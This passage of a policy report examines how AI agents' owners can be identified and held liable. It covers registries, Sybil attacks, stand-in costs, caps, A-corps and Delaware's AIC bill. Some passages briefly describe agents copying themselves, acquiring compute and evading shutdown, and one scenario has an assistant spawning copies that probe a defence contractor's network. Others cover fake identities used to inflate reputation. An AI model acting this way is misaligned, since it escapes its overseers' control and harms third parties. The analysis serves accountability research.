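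A few issuers can account for much of the abuse. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* reports that 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million generic domain names registered in 2025 were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Five registrars had sold half of the blocklisted names. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* cautions that the study counts every blocklisted name as a problem, and that the largest registrars would have many bad names even if they were careful. But size can't explain why some registrars and registries had more than half of their new names blocklisted, in some cases up to 80%.

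Issuers of agent credentials may find it harder than domain registrars to screen their customers. Phishing names were much more common at registrars that let software open accounts or register names, and an obvious precaution would be to require a person to do these steps by hand. An issuer whose customers start thousands of agents can hardly require that. A dishonest customer's software could also apply to every issuer in an afternoon and keep using the one with the weakest checks.

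Lenient jurisdictions mostly break the link between a person and the consequences. Montana lets out-of-state drivers register their cars through local companies, but a Californian who does this still drives the car in California, where the state can find it and tax it. An agent can move to a server in another country within minutes and keep dealing with the same customers. If its register is also abroad, investigators may not even be able to identify the recorded principal.

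People can also avoid consequences by discarding an identity after they use it. A phisher who paid a dollar or two for a domain name loses little when a registrar takes it down. Reid and colleagues note that an agent without a lasting identity can cheat one party and present itself as a different agent to the next. Its owner can copy its instructions and memory to a replacement that works just as well. The owner loses only the old agent's reputation, if it had one.

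Consequences can also fail when the owner is known and willing to help. Reid and colleagues describe the risk that an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. Its actions might still be attributable to the organisation that first deployed it, but that organisation couldn't stop it. They suggest limits on spending and the number of copies, which the deployer would have to set beforehand.

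### Where agents are easier to hold

A plate camera can't slow down the speeding car it photographs, but a shop's server can check an agent's credential before accepting an order. It can do this for every order at almost no cost. The server can also keep a record, whereas someone who receives a threatening phone call may have only the caller's number and a memory of the voice.

The record's usefulness depends on how much of the agent's activity it covers. He and colleagues call the actions that leave a verified record the "accountability surface", and describe three levels of detail. If Li's agent proves its identity once per session, the wholesaler knows that it connected on Tuesday. If it proves its identity on each call, the wholesaler can tie a particular request to it. If it also signs each message, the wholesaler can show that the agent asked for 40 sacks of flour and not 4. More detail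 makes disputes easier to settle, but also gives businesses more material for profiling Li.

Issuers can also withdraw an agent's credential quickly. In China's system, revocation takes effect at the next call that a service verifies, while a driver can keep using a cancelled license plate until somebody stops the car. Suspending phishing domain names within about an hour didn't seem to deter phishers, and an agent could place hundreds of orders in that time. Revocation will therefore protect shops mainly if it works within seconds or if each agent has a low spending limit.

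### The chance of reaching the person responsible

Suppose one agent runs on a large company's platform and its owner is merely careless, while another runs on private hardware and its owner is trying to hide. The percentages below are invented, because nobody has measured them for agents. Each is the chance that one of the four links holds if the earlier ones did, so multiplying an agent's four percentages gives the chance that its whole chain holds.

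| Link | Careless owner, company platform | Hiding owner, private hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the act to the agent | 90% | 50% |
| From the agent to a recorded principal | 95% | 30% |
| From the recorded principal to the person in charge | 90% | 50% |
| From that person to a consequence | 60% | 30% |
| Whole chain | 46% | 2% |

Technical standards can do most to improve the first two links. Perfecting only the first, for instance by getting every agent to sign its requests, would raise the chance of reaching the hiding owner from about 2% to 4.5%. Perfecting both would raise it to 15%. Raising it further would require better ways of finding the person behind a stand-in and making them pay.

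An average can make the register look useful despite this problem. If careless owners cause 90 of every 100 harmful acts and owners trying to hide cause the other 10, the system reaches the responsible person in about 42 cases, but almost none of them would involve the owners trying to hide.

The odds also determine how large a penalty has to be. For a fraud that earns $1,000, a penalty deters a calculating owner only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds $1,000. The penalty would have to be about $2,200 for the careless owner and about $44,000 for the hiding owner. If the hiding owner's chance of paying rose to 15%, the required penalty would fall to about $6,700. Few stand-ins could pay even that, so the penalty would usually be uncollectable and fail to deter.

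### Douceur's result on fake identities

Agents could try to do without issuers by testing strangers themselves and vouching for those who pass. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether such a system can stop one party from posing as many. To do so, a computer that knows others only through their messages would have to be able to tell that two identities belong to two different parties.

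Douceur assumed a friendly network, in which messages always arrive and nobody can break the encryption. If the fakes succeed even there, they will succeed on a worse network. Without a trusted authority, the computer can give each identity a task that uses up most of a machine's capacity, such as a hard puzzle, or it can rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

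- **Unequal resources.** The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine. An attacker with 500 times that machine's power can pass as 500 parties.
- **Tests at different times.** If the computer tests identities one after another, an attacker can solve a puzzle for one, then reuse the same machine for the next. There is no limit to how many it can create.
- **Vouching.** If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker who controls three accepted identities can use them to admit any number of others.
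- **Uncoordinated vouchers.** Suppose 1,000 honest parties test newcomers at times of their own choosing, and ten vouchers are enough. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can show a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 accepted.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, fake identities are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. The parties would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same moment, and accepting an identity would have to require more vouchers than there are dishonest parties in the system.

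These conditions are even less realistic for agents. One owner may have only a phone's computing power while another has a data centre's, and agents come and go all day. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent could register four identities and use three of them to praise the fourth, so that the praise appears to come from three separate customers. If each identity were tied to a verified principal, the reputation system could detect that all four had the same owner and ignore the praise.

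Under Douceur's assumptions, an authority is necessary but not sufficient. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and revoke stolen identities. Even if the authority did all this perfectly, a thousand of the real people it verified could all work for the same recruiter.

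Douceur's result is also about counting parties rather than naming them, so a personhood credential could provide the authority his argument requires while leaving everyone anonymous. A forum that can tolerate a few fake members only has to make them impractical to create in large numbers.

### What a stand-in costs per agent

If the recruiter who pays a stand-in $200 to pass a face scan also spends 5 cents setting up each agent, and the stand-in's identity covers *m* agents, each agent costs $200/*m* + $0.05. That is $200.05 for a single agent, $20.05 each for ten, $2.05 each for a hundred and $0.25 each for a thousand.

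The next table shows how different rules would change the cost of running 1,000 agents for a year. It assumes the stand-in charges $20 for each later scan. If every agent needs its own monthly scan, it assumes $100 for the day instead, because 1,000 scans at 30 seconds each take more than eight hours.

| Rule | Recruiter's cost per agent | Burden on honest owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One scan per person, no cap | $0.25 | One scan |
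| Stricter scan that doubles the stand-in's price | $0.45 | A harder scan for everyone |
| Monthly scan for each person | $0.47 | Twelve scans a year |
| Monthly scan for each agent | $1.45 | A day's work a month for a business with 1,000 agents |
| Deposit of $5 per agent, lost after misuse | $5.25 | $5 per agent that the owner can't spend |
| Cap of ten agents per person | $20.05 | None for small owners; larger ones need an exemption |
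| Cap of ten and a monthly scan for each person | $42.05 | Both of the above |

The deposit figure holds only if the issuer catches all 1,000 agents. If it catches half, the cost is $2.75 each, not counting interest on the deposit.

The cap raises the cost far more than stricter or more frequent scans, because the recruiter needs 100 stand-ins instead of one. But it works only if somebody can count all of a person's agents. If five registers each allowed ten agents and didn't compare records, one stand-in could cover 50, and the cost would fall to $4.05 per agent. A capped agent might also start 100 helpers that share its key. Ten agents doing this would give the recruiter 1,000 helpers for about 20 cents each. A service would therefore also have to limit how much each person's agents can spend or request in total.

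Evidence from other systems supports caps, though it comes from calculations rather than trials. Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides its users' internet addresses, limits how many servers can share one address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. *Identity Amortization* calculates that to run a quarter of the servers in one important role, an attacker would have needed 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. The higher limit cut the total cost of the attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive addresses are compared with running the servers.

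The same paper compares limiting the number of accounts per phone number with raising the price of phone verification, using prices from 2013 and 2014. In one example, honest users buy single verification codes and attackers buy SIM cards that each cover five accounts, so adding a cent to the price of a code raises costs only for honest users. Limiting each number to three accounts raises the attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 without raising the cost for a person with one account. The limit might inconvenience a family that shares a number.

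Repeated checks are more useful against someone who keeps identities for a long time. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) observes that the cost per period of a one-off check falls the longer the owner keeps the identity. The $200 stand-in costs $16.67 a month over one year and $3.33 a month over five. The paper proposes making every identity complete a fresh calculation in each period, all by the same deadline. Each step of the calculation needs the result of the one before, so adding processors doesn't speed it up.

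In their tests, one processor core could keep only one identity active per period this way, compared with about 80,000 when each identity only had to send a signed message. They estimate that faster ordinary processors would give an attacker a two- to eightfold advantage, so 1,000 identities would need roughly 125 to 500 of them running at once. An honest device would need only a few seconds per period. The processing costs less than a cent per identity per month, so the method limits how many identities an attacker can run at once much more than it raises the price. It also doesn't show who owns them.

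*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) uses human effort instead. If a person can solve at most 20 challenges in the time allowed, 1,000 identities need at least 50 people, and the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of identities. This depends on tasks that people can do quickly and AI can't, which are becoming difficult to find. Honest owners would also have to keep solving challenges for their agents, which would reduce the time the agents save them.

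### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Each of the seven patterns has at least one countermeasure with some evidence behind it, but the quality of that evidence varies a lot.

| Pattern | Best-supported countermeasure | Evidence | Cost to honest users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No identifier | Make identifiers free and automatic, then restrict those without one | The spread of HTTPS | Owners of unusual or old software lose access |
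| False details | Check before the identifier starts working | Fewer phishing names at registrars that do this | Delay, and exclusion of people without papers |
| Stand-in owner | Cap what one person can cover | Calculations for phone numbers and Tor | Large owners and families need exemptions |
| Stolen or copied credential | Credentials that expire quickly | Many victims of key theft don't notice it | Agents stop when a renewal fails |
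| Careless issuer | Stop accepting the issuer | Browser makers' removal of DigiNotar | Its honest customers have to find another issuer |
| Lenient jurisdiction | Show where the identifier comes from | Prices of fake accounts | Suspicion of honest foreigners |
| Discarded identity | Low limits for newcomers | The price of certificates with a good reputation | A slow start for new owners |

HTTPS has the strongest record, since nearly every public website adopted it. Browser makers became strict with sites that lacked it only after certificates were free and easy to renew. Agent software could likewise sign requests by default before websites begin to refuse unsigned ones. Because people's browsers don't sign requests, the first services to refuse unsigned ones would have to be those meant only for agents.

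Evidence from the domain name market also gives fairly good support for checks before activation. The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* adds that registration restrictions don't seem to deter legitimate customers, but anyone who gave up before buying a name wouldn't be in the data. The larger doubt is whether the checks reduce abuse or only move it, as happened when spammers left .cn, and agents could change issuers even faster than spammers changed domains.

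The case for short-lived credentials is weaker because they do little against someone who can keep applying for new ones, as Fox Tempest did with Microsoft's 72-hour certificates. But a credential that expires within hours does limit the damage from a stolen key, even if nobody notices the theft. Most of the software publishers that confirmed a key theft hadn't known about it, so they couldn't have asked anyone to revoke the key.

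Removing a careless issuer can be very effective when a few companies control access, as the browser makers did in DigiNotar's case. It works less well when new issuers are easy to set up. For example, phone companies that the FCC has banned tend to come back under other names. A short list of accepted issuers would prevent that, but it would also give those issuers power over who may run an agent.

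Prices for fake accounts suggest that showing an account's country may make lenient jurisdictions less useful for evasion. Fake WhatsApp accounts cost an average of $1.02 and Telegram accounts $0.89, according to the University of Cambridge, while accounts on Meta cost $0.08. Part of the gap probably comes from the visible phone numbers on WhatsApp and Telegram, which reveal an account's country, though other differences between the platforms may matter too. A service could similarly show the country of the issuer that checked an agent's owner, or apply lower limits to issuers it can't hold accountable. The Cambridge researchers recommend labelling accounts by country, but also found that many vendors help customers get round such labels.

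Low limits for newcomers would make an established identity worth keeping. One seller charged extra for software certificates that already had a good reputation, which suggests that criminals would pay to avoid starting without one. Deposits might have a similar effect, since phishers are sensitive to small differences in price. The Internet Society puts the mean price of a malicious domain name at $4.71, against $8.62 for a harmless one. Both measures are harder on a new shop with one honest agent than on a large company that can afford the deposits and has agents with established records.

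## Whether standards can hold owners to account without law

Much of the appeal of technical standards is that a website can ask a new agent for a deposit, or turn it away, without waiting for legislation. Supporters also expect standards to work across borders, change faster than statutes, stop harm before it happens and keep disputes out of court. The older schemes have only partly met each of these expectations.

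### Borders, speed and the need for courts

Browsers in Brazil and Japan check website certificates the same way, and neither country had to pass a law. But a certificate proves only control of a domain, which means the same thing everywhere. Credentials that identify people or companies are harder to use across borders, because two countries can adopt the same signature format and still disagree about whose signatures to trust. Countries are still working out how to accept each other's signed phone calls, and Europe doesn't recognise agent owners verified by China's police ministry.

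Speed depends on who decides. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar quickly, on their own authority. ICANN, where registrars help write the rules that bind them, was still debating in early 2026 how to carry out its 2015 recommendations on proxy services, which is slow even compared with legislation.

A shop that checks a delegation token can refuse a $500 gift card purchase before anyone loses money, whereas a lawsuit would come months later. But a valid token doesn't prove that a message is true or that nobody has hijacked the agent. Refusal can also move the harm elsewhere, as it did when Shambaugh rejected MJ Rathbun's code.

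If a service can recognise the agents it wants to refuse, it can block them without going to court. Amazon couldn't reliably recognise Perplexity's assistant, so it sued. Standards seem to replace courts mainly where nearly everyone has already adopted them.

### What refusal leaves undone

Revoking a fraudulent agent's credential protects other shops from it, but doesn't repay the shop it has already defrauded. The owner can also still profit. An owner who steals $1,000 and loses an identity that cost $20 is $980 ahead.

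Many harms also happen where nobody checks anything. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect businesses to demand identification from agents in high-stakes deals, but give four reasons why this won't be enough:

- **Strangers.** A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it, so had no chance to ask for a credential.
- **Deception.** An agent can present a false credential, and people who don't know how to check it will believe it.
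- **Complicity.** A money launderer and a customer may both prefer an anonymous agent.
- **Wilful blindness.** Checks cost money and drive some customers away, while a business that doesn't check can say it didn't know.

Some phone companies kept taking SK Teleco's calls even though they had learned of the scams through tracebacks. A standard gives a service the means to refuse bad traffic, but the service may earn more by accepting it.

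### The power to exclude

If services start refusing unidentified agents, whoever decides which identifiers count will have power over everyone who wants to use an agent. Google has this kind of power over Android apps, and China's State Information Center could gain it over agents. Cloudflare could shut an operator out of many websites with one decision.

*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that legal uncertainty about liability favours large companies, because they can afford to manage it. A small developer who can't tell whether liability for a customer's agent could bankrupt the business may leave the market.

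One reply from defenders of standards is to make credentials available to everyone, as Let's Encrypt did for websites. But Let's Encrypt doesn't check people's identities, and an issuer that does has to turn some people away and can make mistakes.

Appeals could correct the mistakes if they were quick, but Mr X waited thirteen months for Birmingham to cancel his penalties. A shop whose ordering agent had stopped working could go out of business in that time.

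Competing registries would let a person rejected by one try another. But dishonest owners could do the same, and the registries would have to share their counts to enforce a cap on agents per person. This would recreate the central record that competition was supposed to avoid. Accepting such a record is probably worthwhile for payments, where a stand-in with a thousand agents can do damage, but not for posting in a forum.

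### Combining standards with law

A legislature can require a standard, as the United States did for signed caller ID. A legal requirement doesn't guarantee that everyone will comply, and some standards, such as HTTPS, have spread without one. Legal requirements are most useful where companies profit from not checking.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would require businesses to check an agent's registration before trading with it, much as American employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker is authorised to work. A government could then stop an agent from trading by revoking its registration. The rule would also apply to foreign agents, because they would need to register to trade in the country.

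Another option is to make the last identifiable party pay, as the law does with a car's registered keeper. Suppose a messaging company has 1,000 customers who each pay $4 a month and whose agents nobody can trace. Every month, five of the agents each defraud strangers of $1,000. The company earns $4,000 and the strangers lose $5,000, but the company would lose money by dropping these customers. If it had to cover the losses from any agent it couldn't trace, it would lose $1,000 a month by keeping them. Spending $1 per customer on identity checks would then make sense. The company would still earn $3,000 if everyone stayed, and the victims would know whom to sue.

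The figures are invented. Under this rule, the company might record five stand-ins and claim it had met its duty, so it would also have to be held responsible for careless checks. It might also drop every customer who was expensive to verify, including honest ones.

Deposits and insurance can compensate victims even when nobody finds the owner. Chaffer and colleagues point to maritime law, which has long treated ships as liable in their own right when the owners were distant or unknown. Holding a ship liable is practical because it is valuable and a court can seize it in port. A copy of an AI agent is worth almost nothing, so a claim against it is useful only if somebody has set aside money to pay it.

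An insurer would also have a reason to check an owner's record, since it would lose money on bad customers. But it can price the risk only if it recognises those customers when they return. Chaffer and colleagues therefore want identities that an owner can't transfer or discard. The credentials they propose would stay attached to an agent as it moved between services, although an owner could presumably still start again with a new agent in someone else's name.

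### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which combines registration, liability and company law. They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The AI agents that probed the routers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

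There are two identity problems. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human principal, which most schemes for agents are meant to do. "Thick" identity separates the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals, so that a court can penalise the right one.

Arbel and colleagues want thick identity because penalising the owner does little good when the owner couldn't reasonably have predicted or prevented the agent's act. They compare this with a shop employee who commits murder. The employer may sometimes share the blame, but the law would be absurd if it could punish only the employer.

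An A-corp is a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can own property, make contracts and be sued. It would work like this:

1. The owner registers the company and gives a secret key to the AI that manages it.
2. The manager issues narrower tokens to other agents, much as Ana's shopping agent did for its checkout agent. One copy may inspect the router settings, and another may spend up to $100.
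3. A business checks the agent's signature against a national registry, which records the company's owners, its public keys and the limits on each key. It doesn't have to decide whether two copies are "the same" agent.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the tokens back to the company and its owner. The company can't escape by arguing that a sub-agent exceeded its authority.

Businesses wouldn't normally see the owner's name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is.

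An A-corp solves the thin problem only if its registered owner is the real one. A nominee could own an A-corp as easily as any other shell company. The proposal requires identifiable human owners and cites the federal law on beneficial ownership as an example, but FinCEN has exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting under that law.

The owners would also have limited liability, so they would normally lose no more than they had invested. If an A-corp with $10,000 caused $1 million in losses, its victims would recover 1% of their losses. A court could "pierce the veil" and make the owners pay the rest if the company had too little capital, if they had mixed its money with their own, or if it was a front for fraud. Owners would also be liable for wrongs they ordered. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to register, and would accept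 stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

Their solution to the thick problem relies on a prediction about incentives. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. The AI in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid harms that could lead to damages. A-corps that chose badly would be robbed or go broke. The survivors would behave like single agents with something to lose, and courts could deter them with ordinary penalties.

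This idea is ingenious, but it assumes that the AI plans far enough ahead for a legal judgment to affect its choices. An AI that can finish its task within days has little reason to avoid a judgment two years later. It might also move its work to another company before the first one had to pay.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant public actions. Businesses would have to check agents' credentials and could share liability if they didn't. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care. People acting for themselves would face no new checks, which leaves a familiar gap because an agent working in Ana's logged-in browser looks like Ana.

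### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware may be the first American state to try something similar. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), managed by an AI agent, for a 30-month test. Each AIC would have one member, the equivalent of an owner, and would have to hold a minimum amount of cash. The member would have to accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts and be able to shut the agent down. The law would presume that the agent intended its acts and their foreseeable consequences, so a claimant wouldn't have to prove intent.

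The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) explains that the member would not be liable for the company's debts unless they underfunded it or used it for fraud or deliberate crime. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai argue that an AIC would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They also warn that the activity might otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Both have an interest in the plan, since the Secretary of State would run the test and Norm Ai is helping to build the framework.

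An AIC may not identify the person accountable for an AI agent. In the test, the member has to be a Delaware company or other legal entity, and the public certificate gives only the member's name, so someone who looks up an AIC could find a second company. The draft requires a registered agent, the firm that receives legal papers, to hold contact details for a human representative. That would help a claimant start a lawsuit, but the representative need not be the person in charge.

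Applicants to Delaware's proposed test of AI-run companies would have to disclose their key personnel's criminal convictions to the state. However, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that many of the records would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Decisions about the test would also be exempt from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which gives little support to the hope that appeals will restrain the power to exclude.

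Critics see the AIC mainly as protection for owners. In *Alternative Entities*, Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and notes that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the shield would work. In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature.

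In late May, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on companies run by AI, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) fear that the country will become a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

### Identifiers without a new law

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue in the online magazine AI Frontiers that agents need shared infrastructure (laws, protocols and institutions) before courts and banks can hold anyone responsible for them. They mention that investigators traced an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would be harder to find.

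The plan came out of an August workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An owner would register an agent with a third-party registry, which would give it a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but the registry could trace it to a legal person. A separate profile could list the agent's owner, its model and what it is allowed to do. A business could ignore the identifier and profile for a small sale, confirm that an identifier exists for a larger one, or ask for parts of the profile before letting an agent move a large sum. Neutral third parties could hold the sensitive details and release them through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

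Hadfield and colleagues write that tying agents to accountable people needs no new legislation or government body, because companies could start with existing standards. That makes it much easier to begin, but it also leaves every check optional. A business that would rather not know who owns an agent can ignore its identifier, and the owners people most need to find can decline to register.

In her own paper, Hadfield is more sceptical of voluntary schemes. She writes in a footnote that private registries can manage relations only between the parties to a deal and the registry's members. Third parties, such as a person whom an agent defames, would need public registration. The two positions are compatible if the voluntary system is a first stage, but that stage will mostly cover people who were willing to be found.

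### What current law can and can't do

Some lawyers and engineers think existing law is nearly enough. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that the interfaces through which agents reach other services already limit what they can do, and that better training can address much of the remaining risk. But Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that training also doesn't assure a shop that some human will answer for an agent whose user tells it to break the law.

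American law generally assigns responsibility for an AI agent's actions to the people and companies behind it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A federal law from 2000 lets software form a binding contract if its action is legally attributable to the person being bound. Employers and other principals can be liable for what their agents do within the scope of the agents' authority, and courts may extend this rule to AI. California bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.

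A reader replying to Hadfield and colleagues on AI Frontiers pointed to Article 25 of the European Union's AI Act. Under it, a company that puts its name on a high-risk AI system or substantially modifies one takes on the duties of the system's provider, even if nobody has registered an agent. But the reader concedes that the article covers only high-risk systems, which would leave out most shopping and coding agents. The duties also concern matters such as documentation and risk management, so they don't by themselves compensate victims.

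All these rules assign responsibility, but they can be applied only to a person or company that has been identified. Under a rule like California's, MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't have escaped a claim by blaming the agent, but Shambaugh didn't know whom to sue. As Hadfield notes, a claimant has to deliver legal papers to somebody at an address. A claimant suing a company can find out who receives the papers, and where, from a public register without having to find the shareholders, but most agents have no such entry.

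American courts can sometimes order a platform to hand over an anonymous user's details so a lawsuit can proceed. This works when the platform has asked for those details and the user has answered truthfully. If MJ Rathbun's operator signed up to GitHub with a throwaway email address, a court order would produce that address but not the operator's name.
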